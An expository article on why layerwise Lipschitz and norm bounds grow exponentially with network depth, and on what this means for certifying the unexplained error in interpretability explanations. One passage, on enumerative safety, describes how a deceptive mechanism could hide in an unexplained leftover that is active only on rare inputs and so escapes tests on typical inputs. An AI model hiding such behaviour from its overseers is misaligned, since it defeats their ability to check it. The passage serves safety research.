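# Why layerwise Lipschitz and norm bounds grow exponentially with network depth

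## What does a layerwise bound say about the unexplained part of a network?

A layerwise Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on how far a neural network's output can move when its input or something inside it changes. It is calculated by multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change. Interest in such bounds grew after researchers found that a change to an image too small to see can change a classifier's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that the earliest bounds on trained image classifiers were very large.

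The same arithmetic matters in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into algorithms that a person can follow. These explanations nearly always leave part of the network unexplained, and anyone relying on one needs to know how much the unexplained part could change the network's outputs.

### A chain of layers, and what an explanation leaves out

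In its simplest form a network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector called the bias, and puts every entry through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. In the notation of Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, layer k computes

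xₖ = φ(Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where x₀ is the input, Wₖ the matrix, bₖ the bias and φ the nonlinearity. The last layer leaves out φ. Its output is a list of scores, one for each possible answer: one per kind of animal in an image classifier, one per word or word fragment in a language model. The answer with the highest score wins. Language models also contain attention layers, which move information between positions in a text and do not fit this formula.

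An explanation of part of a network is a simpler computation that does nearly the same thing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks put more attention on larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and then copy whatever gets the attention. One matrix governs most of this behavior. It splits into a sum of simple components, the largest of size about 7,800 and the next about 13. The largest alone accounts for the preference for larger numbers, so an explanation can keep it and drop the others, though the others still have some effect in the network.

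The error term is the difference between what a part of the network computes and what it would compute according to the explanation. If a layer has two neurons and the explanation is off by 0.06 on one and 0.08 on the other, the error term is the vector (0.06, 0.08), which has length √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. Let δ be the length of the error term and Δ be the distance that the final list of scores moves as a result. We want to know how large Δ can be when the error term at layer i has length δ.

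### How much a layer can amplify

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The function 3x + 7 has constant 3. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 are one apart, and their outputs, 10 and 13, are three apart. The 7 cancels when we subtract the outputs, and for the same reason the bias of a linear layer doesn't affect that layer's Lipschitz constant. ReLU has constant 1, since it never increases the distance between two numbers.

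A Lipschitz bound can be correct and still larger than it needs to be. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier papers gave the sigmoid, another common nonlinearity, a Lipschitz constant of 1, when the exact value is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid upper bound, but it adds an unnecessary factor of 4 at every sigmoid layer.

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all possible inputs, while a local one holds only near a given point or within a given region. For example, x² stretches distances by at most 2 between 0 and 1 and by at most 20 between 0 and 10, but there is no limit over all numbers, so it has local constants and no global one. Luo and colleagues review several bounds for standard attention, all of which depend on the size of the input, and conclude that the layer isn't globally Lipschitz either. Anyone who wants a layerwise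 bound for a language model therefore has to fix a region first and show that the activations stay inside it.

The Lipschitz constant of a matrix W is called its spectral norm, written ‖W‖. It is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of W (the singular values are the sizes of the simple components mentioned above). For example, a matrix that multiplies the first entry of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. The error (0.06, 0.08) has length 0.1, so the bound on its length after multiplication is 0.3. The actual result is (0.18, 0.04), which has length of about 0.18. An error of length 0.1 would reach 0.3 only if it lay entirely along the first entry. In the transformers of Gross and colleagues, the whole attention matrix has a spectral norm of about 7,800, which falls to about 13 when the largest component is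 removed.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is easier to compute than the spectral norm and never smaller. For the matrix just described, it is √(9 + 0.25) ≈ 3.04, only slightly larger than the spectral norm. But a 100-by-100 matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10.

These pieces combine by a simple rule. If one function stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. For a chain of K layers with ReLU in between, an error of length δ in the output of layer i can therefore move the scores by at most

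Δ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖Wᵢ₊₂‖ · ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ · δ.

The factor in front of δ is the product bound for the remaining layers. Each layer after the error contributes a factor, so the bound usually grows exponentially with depth. If the explanation is also off at other layers, the bounds for the separate errors add up. Syed and Hu call the product bound arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, but warn that it can be far too pessimistic. People still use it because the alternatives take a lot of computation. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow.

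### When a moved score changes the answer

A limit on Δ becomes useful when we can compare it with the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of a wrong one. If the scores are 12, 7 and 3 and the first answer is correct, the margin is 5. A language model turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so a margin of 5 makes the correct word e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as the next most probable word.

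How much margin can a change of length Δ use up? The worst that can happen is that the whole change goes into the two scores that matter and splits evenly between them, so that the correct score falls by Δ/√2 and the rival's rises by Δ/√2. The gap then shrinks by 2Δ/√2 = √2·Δ. A change spread over other scores, or split unevenly, closes the gap by less. So the answer cannot change as long as

√2·Δ < margin.

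Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this test for disturbances at the input of a classifier in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They showed that if L bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, no disturbance shorter than margin/(√2·L) can change the answer. The result also applies to an error at layer i, because the later layers form a network whose input is the activations at layer i. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the guarantee, including the constant √2, is tight when the Lipschitz property is all that one knows about the network, so any improvement requires further facts about the particular weights.

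Suppose the margin is 5 and a researcher has shown that the error term can move the scores by at most Δ = 0.1. Then √2·Δ ≈ 0.14, far below 5, so the answer for this input stays the same whatever the unexplained part computes. If the best available bound is instead Δ = 8,600, which a product over many layers can easily reach, then √2·Δ ≈ 12,160, and the test would need a margin more than two thousand times as large.

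The true change in the scores may still be 0.1, or zero, so this second result is not bad news about the network. The limit of 8,600 is correct, but it doesn't rule out any ranking of the answers. A vacuous bound is a true bound that rules out nothing, such as an error rate of at most 300% or an accuracy of at least 0%. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) draws the same distinction for certifiers, programs that certify a classifier's answer as stable under small disturbances. A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose answer a small disturbance can change. A certifier that certifies no input at all is therefore sound but vacuous.

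The test has two limits that matter for interpretability. First, it applies to one input at a time, and margins vary between inputs. When two answers are nearly tied, even a tiny error can swap them, though this is often harmless because the two may be synonyms. A researcher concerned about one specific answer can apply the same inequality to the gap between its score and the winning score. Second, the test measures stability, not correctness. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate for a confidently wrong model guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Similarly, an error term that passes the test leaves the network and its explanation with the same answer, but that answer may be wrong.

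### Small, provably small, and small on typical inputs

"The leftover is small" can mean several things, and much confusion about error terms comes from sliding between them.

To claim without qualification that the error is small is to claim that the leftover never changes the scores enough to matter, on any input. This can be true even if nobody can prove it. Brau and colleagues similarly treat robustness as logically independent of the ability to certify it. A classifier may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because its exact distance to the decision boundary can be computed for every input, but it is still easy to fool if those distances are tiny.

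The error is provably small if a checkable argument limits its effect on every input in a stated set. This standard applies even to how one computes a spectral norm. The floating-point paper points out that the norm cannot be computed exactly and that the usual method, power iteration, approaches it from below. The computed norms may therefore be slightly too small, so their product estimates the bound but does not prove it. Sound certification needs a method that approaches the value from above.

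The weakest claim is that the error is small on typical inputs, and experiments usually support this one. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of their networks' attention computation that depends on the order of the four numbers, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is good evidence that the deleted part hardly matters on average, but the answer may still have changed on individual inputs. The result also covers only the case where zeros replace the deleted part. The gap between typical and worst cases can be very wide in larger networks. Brau and colleagues observe that harmful disturbances to an image are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. A researcher could therefore see a classifier pass every test with random disturbances and still learn little about what an attacker would find.

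In the four-number task, one could close the gap by running all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs, which is too many to run, so a claim about all of them needs an argument.

Some of the hopes that people attach to interpretability are claims about all inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that they would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, but that it was unclear how anyone could show this. They thought a promising tool was a complete list of the model's features, the basic properties of the input that its activations represent. Such a list would let researchers make statements that hold for every feature, and so begin to argue that certain mechanisms are absent. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) traces the name "enumerative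 safety" to this idea. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note, Olah (2023) explains that ordinary testing is not enough because machine learning normally measures averages over a distribution, while the worry is about the worst case and about inputs unlike those in the distribution. He calls the plan highly speculative.

Checking a list of a network's features for signs of deception can miss a mechanism that the list leaves out. Suppose the listed features reproduce a layer's activations up to an error of length δ, and none of them has to do with deception. The leftover vector might be noise, or it might carry exactly the mechanism the researcher was looking for, active on one input in a billion, where measurements on typical inputs would not catch it. The researcher could rule out this danger without understanding the leftover by proving that it can never lift a dangerous answer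 above a harmless one. Such a proof has to assume that the unexplained part takes whatever values do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. They report that worst-case noise can grow quickly from one component to the next even when the measured noise is small, and that the resulting bounds can be vacuous.

Some people want to understand networks completely without requiring proof. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research orientations. An Alignment Forum post defending that pursuit, *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures its author can think of, and recommends starting with weaker measures and working up. A commenter objected that a perfect answer to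 any question about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, and thought this unattainable. The commenter had once been more hopeful about decent heuristic arguments that fall short of proof, but now thought these were also hard in practice, partly because the rest of a network can compensate when a researcher removes a component.

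## Why does the bound grow exponentially with depth?

The product bound rests on a property of matrix norms called submultiplicativity. The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms:

‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖.

The norm of a matrix product AB is at most ‖A‖ · ‖B‖. For any vector v, Bv is at most ‖B‖ times as long as v, and ABv is at most ‖A‖ times as long as Bv, so ABv is at most ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ times as long as v. This bound accounts for the length of Bv but not its direction, so it is often larger than the true norm.

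The same argument, with functions in place of matrices, gives the rule for multiplying Lipschitz constants along a chain of layers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) states this product bound for several ways of measuring length, for chains whose nonlinearities have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For example, if the length of a vector is the absolute value of its largest entry, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, which is easier to compute than a singular value.

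If every layer has constant L, the product over K layers is L^K, which grows exponentially with depth when L is greater than 1. The layers can also have different norms. For example, a layer of norm 3 followed by one of norm 1/3 leaves the product unchanged. For a fixed geometric mean of the norms, the product grows exponentially with depth if that mean is above 1 and shrinks exponentially if it is below 1.

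### Errors at every layer

An explanation is rarely wrong at one layer only. Suppose a researcher replaces every layer of a network by its explanation and runs the two side by side. Let eᵢ be the distance between their activations after layer i. Two things contribute to eᵢ. The input to layer i is already off by eᵢ₋₁, and the layer can stretch that to at most Lᵢ·eᵢ₋₁. The explanation of layer i also adds an error term of its own, of length δᵢ. Together they give

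eᵢ ≤ Lᵢ · eᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ.

Lᵢ and δᵢ can be defined in two ways. If Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the explained layer, δᵢ is the error on the activations that the real network produces, which a researcher can measure. If Lᵢ is the constant of the real layer, δᵢ has to cover the activations of the explained network, which may differ from any that the real network produces. Either definition is valid, but taking Lᵢ from one and δᵢ from the other is not.

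Both runs start from the same input, so e₀ = 0 and e₁ ≤ δ₁. After two layers the limit is L₂δ₁ + δ₂, and after three it is L₃L₂δ₁ + L₃δ₂ + δ₃. After K layers,

e_K ≤ δ₁ · (L₂ · … · L_K) + δ₂ · (L₃ · … · L_K) + … + δ_K.

Each layer's error gets multiplied by the constants of all the layers after it. When all the constants equal L and all the error terms equal δ, the sum is δ · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)), which for L ≠ 1 equals δ · (L^K − 1)/(L − 1). With an error of 0.01 in each layer, it comes to:

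| Constant of each layer | Limit after 32 layers | Limit after 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 44 |
| 1.5 | about 8,600 | about 3.7 billion |

The limit of 8,600 comes from the earlier example, where it was far too large to be useful with a margin of 5. At L = 1, the errors add up to 32 × 0.01 = 0.32, and doubling the depth doubles the limit. Below 1, each layer shrinks the accumulated error before adding its own, so the limit never exceeds δ/(1 − L), here 0.1, at any depth. Above 1, each layer multiplies the accumulated error by L, so the limit grows exponentially with depth.

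Making the error terms smaller helps little in deep networks. The bound is proportional to δ, so halving every error term halves it, but at L = 1.5 adding two layers more than doubles it. Reducing the bound from 8,600 to 0.32 by better explanations alone would require making every error term about 27,000 times smaller. Lowering L from 1.5 to 1 gives the same reduction without changing the error terms. With a margin of 5 and 32 layers, the test √2·Δ < margin passes only if L is below about 1.13.

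An error's contribution to the bound also depends on its layer. At L = 1.5, the first layer's error accounts for a third of the total and the first five layers' errors for 87%, so explaining the last layers better would hardly lower the bound. At L = 0.9, the last layer contributes its full 0.01 and the first only about 0.0004. Researchers usually can't choose these constants, because the network is already trained by the time they try to explain it.

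### When the weights themselves change

Pruning removes weights or whole units to make a network smaller, and quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Both introduce errors in the weights, replacing each matrix Wᵢ with Wᵢ + Uᵢ. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves a lemma that bounds how much this can change the output, and uses it to bound a classifier's error rate on new data.

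Their network is a chain of K matrices with ReLU in between and no biases, and its inputs have length at most B. They require each change to be small compared with its matrix:

‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖ / K.

Under this condition the output moves by at most

e · B · (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_K‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_K‖/‖W_K‖),

where e without a subscript is the number 2.718….

The proof uses the same recurrence. Let a be the activations entering layer i in the original network and â those entering it in the changed one. The original layer computes Wᵢa and the changed layer computes (Wᵢ + Uᵢ)â. The difference between the two splits into

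(Wᵢ + Uᵢ)(â − a) + Uᵢa.

The first piece is the old error after it passes through the changed matrix, which multiplies its length by at most ‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖. The second piece is new error, and its length is at most ‖Uᵢ‖‖a‖. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it can't increase either of them.

The factor e comes from the first piece. By the condition, ‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most (1 + 1/K)·‖Wᵢ‖, so each layer contributes an extra factor of at most 1 + 1/K. Over K layers, the product of these factors is at most (1 + 1/K)^K, which never exceeds e because 1 + x ≤ eˣ for every x. For 32 layers, this limit is about 2.68. Without the condition, the product could grow exponentially with depth. If every matrix changed by a tenth of its norm, it would be 1.1³² ≈ 21.

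The product of the norms comes from the layers on both sides of layer i. The length of a is unknown, so the proof uses an upper limit, B times the product of the norms of all the matrices before layer i. The matrices after layer i then multiply the new error by at most the product of their norms. Together these factors include every norm except ‖Wᵢ‖, so each term is the full product times ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖.

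The lemma's bound is mild relative to B·‖W₁‖·…·‖W_K‖, the upper limit on the output's length. If each of 32 matrices changes by 0.1% of its norm, the lemma limits how far the output moves to about 8.7% of that length. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) has a version that needs no condition on the changes, and it gives about 3.3% in this case.

The problem appears when we convert the percentage into an absolute change and compare it with the margin. Suppose the norms are all 1.5 and B is 1, so the output's length is at most 1.5³² ≈ 431,000. The lemma then allows the output to move by about 37,500. A network with scores in the hundreds of thousands might have margins large enough to absorb this, but scores of 12, 7 and 3 form a vector of length 14 with a margin of 5. If the output moved by 8.7% of its actual length, it would move by about 1.2,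 which is too little to change the answer. The lemma can't guarantee this because it uses only the upper bound of 431,000, not the actual length. The weight changes would have to be about 10,000 times smaller for the lemma to certify the answer.

In *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Dong, Chen and Pan (2017) pruned networks one layer at a time and proved a bound on the total error, which is the solved recurrence with the Frobenius norms of the pruned matrices as the constants. They acknowledged that the product of these norms can be quite large, but relied on the proportional reading, arguing that the output grows by about the same product, so the relative error at the end stays close to the relative error in the layer where it began. This works only if the output is about as large as the product of the norms, which they offer as an approximation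 and which can fail badly. For example, the Frobenius norms of ten 100-by-100 identity matrices multiply to 10¹⁰, but the output is the same as the input.

Quantization leads to the same sum. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) writes each term using the size of the activations entering the layer, then uses a lemma to replace that size with a product of norms. Measuring the activations instead would remove the earlier layers' contribution to the overstatement. However, the resulting limit would hold only for the inputs measured, and the norms of the later layers would still multiply.

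*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier bound for quantization guarantees that multiplies the largest change in any single weight by (N·m + 1)·N·K²·R^(K−1). Here N is the width of the network, K the number of layers, m the largest entry of the input and R a cap on the norm of each weight matrix. With 32 layers, a width of 1,000, R = 1.5 and m = 1, the multiplier is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

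Gonon and colleagues also object that such bounds can differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. If we multiply all the weights into one ReLU neuron by 100 and divide all the weights out of it by 100, the network computes the same function, but the product bound can change. For example, the product of the norms of two successive identity matrices is 1. If we rescale one of the neurons between them this way, the first matrix has norm 100 and the second still has norm 1, so the product becomes 100. Gonon and colleagues show that rescaling can make the older weight-change bounds exceed the true change by an arbitrarily large factor.

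### Residual blocks

Transformers and many deep image classifiers consist of residual blocks, which take an input x and output x + g(x). If the branch g has Lipschitz constant c, the block has a constant of at most 1 + c, because the copied input preserves the distance between two points and the branch adds at most c times that distance. The factor 1 + c can't be below 1, so the bound on an earlier layer's error never shrinks as the error passes through later blocks.

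With c = 0.5 the factor is 1.5, and 32 blocks again give 431,000. The growth stops only if c shrinks as the network gets deeper. If c = 1/K, the product over K blocks is (1 + 1/K)^K, which stays below e at any depth, and if c = s/K it stays below eˢ. A small but fixed c is not enough, since a factor of 1.1 per block also gives exponential growth. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give the example of a branch that returns its input unchanged. The block then computes 2x, and 32 such blocks actually multiply every distance by about 4.3 billion. Blocks in real networks need not behave like this. For randomly initialized residual networks with batch normalization, Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, derived that the typical sensitivity grows as a power law rather than exponentially.

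*SPARE* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the residual version of the recurrence in a method for pruning mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many small networks called experts. The method decides how many experts to delete from each layer. In its bound, each later layer multiplies an error by 1 + αλ, where λ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and α is a scaling factor. *SPARE* calls exact products of these constants intractable for large models and doesn't compute them. The method relies mainly on how evenly the router spreads its weight over the chosen experts. It uses a rough substitute for the products, based on how similar the activations before and after each layer are, only as an optional correction. The good accuracy of the pruned models is therefore not evidence that the bound is tight.

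### Attention

For each position in a text, an attention layer computes a score for every position, including that one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output at that position is the weighted average of vectors computed from all the positions. In standard attention the scores are dot products, so the input affects the output through both the vectors being averaged and the weights.

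Kim and colleagues gave the proof that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant, and its idea is already visible when each position holds a single number. Let the numbers be x₁, …, x_N, and let position i give position j the score a·xᵢ·xⱼ. Now set x₁ = 0. All of its scores are then 0 whatever the other numbers are, so its weights are equal and its output is the plain average. If we increase x₁ a little, the scores change in proportion to the other numbers, and weight moves toward the large positive ones and away from the negative ones (taking a to be positive). The output at position 1 changes at the rate

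a · (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the rate.

If a = 1 and three positions hold 0, 10 and −10, the output at the first position is 0. Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.01 moves this output to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in x₁. If the other two numbers are 100 and −100, the same step moves the output to about 58, nearly 6,000 times the change in x₁.

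"The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" also proposes a replacement for dot-product attention that scores positions by the distance between their vectors. The paper proves that this version has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, provided that the layer uses the same matrix for queries and keys. Its bound in the Euclidean norm still grows with the number of positions N, roughly as √N · log N. The replacement also doesn't help with a model already trained with dot products.

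Standard attention has only a local Lipschitz constant, which according to Luo and colleagues grows with both the length of the text and the size of the input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the need for a bounded set of inputs a minor restriction, because a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. This guarantees that some finite radius exists, but a proof needs a number for it, and the activations that reach a late attention layer have already passed through all the earlier layers. Bounding their size by multiplying the norms of those layers makes the bound on the attention layer's constant grow exponentially with depth. Normalization layers can cap the size at any depth, but *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the normalization layers themselves by a quantity proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is a small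 number that prevents division by zero (for ε = 0.00001, 1/√ε is about 316).

Sharper local bounds exist, such as the one in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), which depends on how the attention weights are distributed. This bound grows faster with the number of positions N than an earlier bound of order √N, but it was smaller in a test on 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-L, a large vision transformer that splits each image into 196 positions. The test compared bounds on the rate of change at those particular images, whereas a proof for a region needs the largest rate anywhere in it. Even with sharper constants for the attention layers, the bound for the whole network is still a product of the layers' constants.

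### Training a transformer to have a small bound

The growth stops when every factor is at most 1, and Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with this aim from the start. They replaced x + g(x) by a weighted average, (N−1)/N · x + 1/N · g(x), where N is now the number of layers. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average, and the bound no longer grows with depth. They also rescaled the attention scores so that the attention layer has a constant of 1 when its inputs have norm 1, removed layer normalization, and capped the norm of every weight matrix throughout training.

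With each matrix's norm capped at 1, a transformer with 145 million parameters had a Lipschitz bound of 10, but its next-token accuracy on internet text was only 21.2%, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Raising the cap to 16 increased accuracy to 39.5% and the bound to 10²⁶⁴. A branch made of two matrices with norm 16 can have a constant of about 227 (the nonlinearity is scaled down slightly), so even with the weighted average, each block in a 24-block network would contribute a factor of (23 + 227)/24 ≈ 10. Attention raises the bound further because its constant depends on the size of the activations, and the limit on that size also rises from layer to layer. The approach did better at small depth. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and a lower loss than a six-layer reference model, though the reference may not have been tuned carefully.

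The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ appears to be far less sensitive than that bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, while the baseline, which has no finite bound, reached 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. That is very likely right, but activation sizes are indirect evidence, because a function whose outputs are all small can still change sharply between two nearby inputs.

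## When is the bound exact, and when is it far too large?

Suppose a network has 32 linear layers, and each multiplies a vector with two entries by the matrix diag(2, 1/2), doubling the first entry and halving the second. An error in the first entry doubles 32 times, so the network amplifies it by 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion. Every layer has norm 2, so the product bound is also 2³², and it is exact here.

If the layers instead alternate between diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2), every layer still has norm 2 and the bound is still 4.3 billion. But each pair of layers multiplies to the identity, so the network returns its input unchanged and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

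These two networks have the same layer norms, so no formula that uses only norms can improve on the product bound. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proves this for ReLU networks by showing that, for any limits on the layers' norms, some network meets the limits and has a Lipschitz constant equal to their product. Than adds that there are uncountably many such networks, but we can conclude little from that about how common they are, since there are also uncountably many networks for which the bound is too large.

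Even an exact bound describes only the error that grows the most. In the chain that always applies diag(2, 1/2), the error (0.01, 0) grows to about 43 million, while (0, 0.01), which has the same length, shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹².

### Alignment between layers

A matrix's top singular vectors are the input direction it stretches most and the output direction it sends that input to. The norm of two successive layers combined equals the product of their norms only if the first layer's top output direction is the direction the second layer stretches most. For example, if both layers are diag(2, 1/2) with a rotation between them, the norm of the combination is 4 with no rotation, about 2.99 at 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. The product bound is 4 in all three cases.

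These losses compound with depth. If a rotation by a random angle precedes every layer, a vector's length grows by a factor of 1.25 per layer (in the geometric mean), which is halfway between 2 and 1/2. After 32 layers the vector is typically about 1,260 times its original length. This growth is exponential, but the bound doubles with every layer and reaches 4.3 billion, which is millions of times larger. A vector in the direction that the whole chain stretches most ends up somewhat longer than a typical one, though its length grows at the same rate per layer.

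*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact condition for linear networks whose layers multiply out to the identity, so that the true constant is 1. The product bound equals 1 only if every matrix has a condition number of 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. This is because the other layers together have to undo whatever any one layer does. For example, a layer diag(2, 1/2) halves one entry, so the rest of the network has to double it. The rest therefore has a norm of at least 2, and the bound is at least 2 × 2 = 4. In general, the bound is at least as large as the condition number of any single layer, and real weight matrices can be very uneven. The attention matrix of Gross and colleagues stretches one direction about 600 times as much as the next.

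### Networks in which the growth is real

Nonlinear networks can also amplify errors exponentially, even when their outputs stay small. The standard example is the tent map, which two ReLU neurons can compute:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint with slope 2, then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Feeding the output back into the same function gives two peaks with slopes of ±4, and each further round doubles the slope. After 32 rounds, the input 0 still gives 0, but the input 2⁻³² gives 1. The outputs always stay between 0 and 1, so the small activations that Newhouse and colleagues observed were only indirect evidence of low sensitivity. The limited range does stop errors from growing beyond 1, which an error of 0.01 can reach after seven rounds.

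The product bound is also too large for this network. The weights into the two neurons are (1, 1), with norm √2, and the weights out of them are (2, −4), with norm √20. Together they contribute a factor of about 6.3 per round, while the true factor is 2. After 32 rounds the bound is 10¹⁶ times the true constant. The neuron with the negative output weight is active only where the other one is too, so the slope is either 2 or 2 − 4 = −2. The norms don't reflect this cancellation, so the bound also allows for the two contributions adding up.

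Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the weights in such constructions are extreme values chosen by hand, and that there is no evidence that trained networks resemble these constructions. They instead studied randomly initialized networks, moving the input along a curve, such as a circular arc between two images, and examining the curve's length after each layer. No network can lengthen a curve by a factor larger than its Lipschitz constant, so if the curve keeps growing with depth, the constant must grow too.

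In their setting every layer has k neurons, and the weights are random with variance σ²/k. For hard tanh, a nonlinearity that cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1, they derived that the expected length grows at least in proportion to

(σ√k / √(σ² + k·σ))^d

after d layers, when the biases are zero. With k = 100 and σ = 4 this is a factor of about 1.96 per layer. The activations can't leave a bounded region, so the curve has to fold back on itself, much as the tent map folds the interval. The largest singular value of a large square random matrix of this kind is close to 2σ, so the product bound grows by about 8 per layer. The true constant therefore grows exponentially in these networks, at a rate somewhere between 1.96 and 8.

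For ReLU networks, Raghu and colleagues gave a rate close to σ per layer, which appears to be too high. Random weights with mean zero are as likely to switch a neuron off as on, so ReLU removes half of the squared length of a small step on average, and the expected length can grow by a factor of at most σ/√2 per layer. The usual initialization for ReLU networks sets σ = √2, which makes this factor 1. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (2021) proves that with random initialization the expected length does not grow with depth and decreases slightly. Multiplying all weights and biases by c multiplies the length by c^d for a network of depth d, so weights that are 10% larger produce exponential growth, by a factor of about 21 over 32 layers.

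At σ = √2, the product bound grows by a factor of about 2.83 per layer, reaching about 3 × 10¹⁴ after 32 layers, while a typical curve does not get longer. The true Lipschitz constant lies in between, since it depends on the worst input and the worst direction.

### Normalization layers

A normalization layer keeps activations bounded by rescaling them to a standard size, but it can also create exponential growth in networks whose weight matrices all have norm 1.

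A valid product bound has to include the normalization layers as well as the weight matrices. Suppose each of 32 layers applies diag(1, 1/2), which never lengthens a vector, and then rescales the result to length 1. Every layer leaves the input (0, 1) unchanged. For a nearby input whose first entry is 2⁻³² times its second, each layer doubles the ratio between the entries, because the matrix halves only the second entry and rescaling doesn't change the ratio. After 32 layers the ratio is 1, so two inputs that were about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart have outputs about 0.77 apart. The product of the weight norms is 1, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is in the billions. The normalization layers can double distances here because they receive vectors as short as 1/2.

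Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove a stricter result for batch normalization in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. The network's input is a batch of examples, arranged as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and then rescales every column to length 1. The network has no activation functions, so any growth must come from the normalization. They prove that for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal matrices gives a Lipschitz constant of at least C·e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and don't depend on m.

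To see how this happens, suppose two features are nearly equal on every example in the batch, so their columns are nearly parallel. Rotating the features by 30 degrees makes one column about 1.37 times as long as before and the other about 0.37 times as long, with a slightly different direction. Rescaling enlarges the short column, and the tangent of the angle between the columns doubles. After 32 layers, two columns that started 2⁻³² radians apart are 45 degrees apart. Features that start exactly equal stay exactly equal, so two almost identical batches end up far apart.

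Soleymani and colleagues prove the general case the same way. They compare a batch in which some feature is an exact combination of the others with a nearby batch in which it is only approximately one. At each layer, they choose an orthogonal matrix that spreads the nearby batch more evenly over all directions, but the first batch can never spread over all of them.

They also tested the result numerically with two features. The pairs of batches from their construction separated exponentially with depth, while for random nearby pairs both the median and the 95th percentile of the amplification stayed almost flat. The experiment may overstate how much depth contributes, because they chose each rotation to spread the features as evenly as possible. For two nearly parallel columns, the best rotation is 45 degrees, which makes them perpendicular in a single layer by enlarging a column of almost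 zero length. If the search found that rotation, the growth in the plot would come from starting with closer pairs at greater depths. The 30-degree example doesn't have this problem, because its columns are never shorter than about 0.37.

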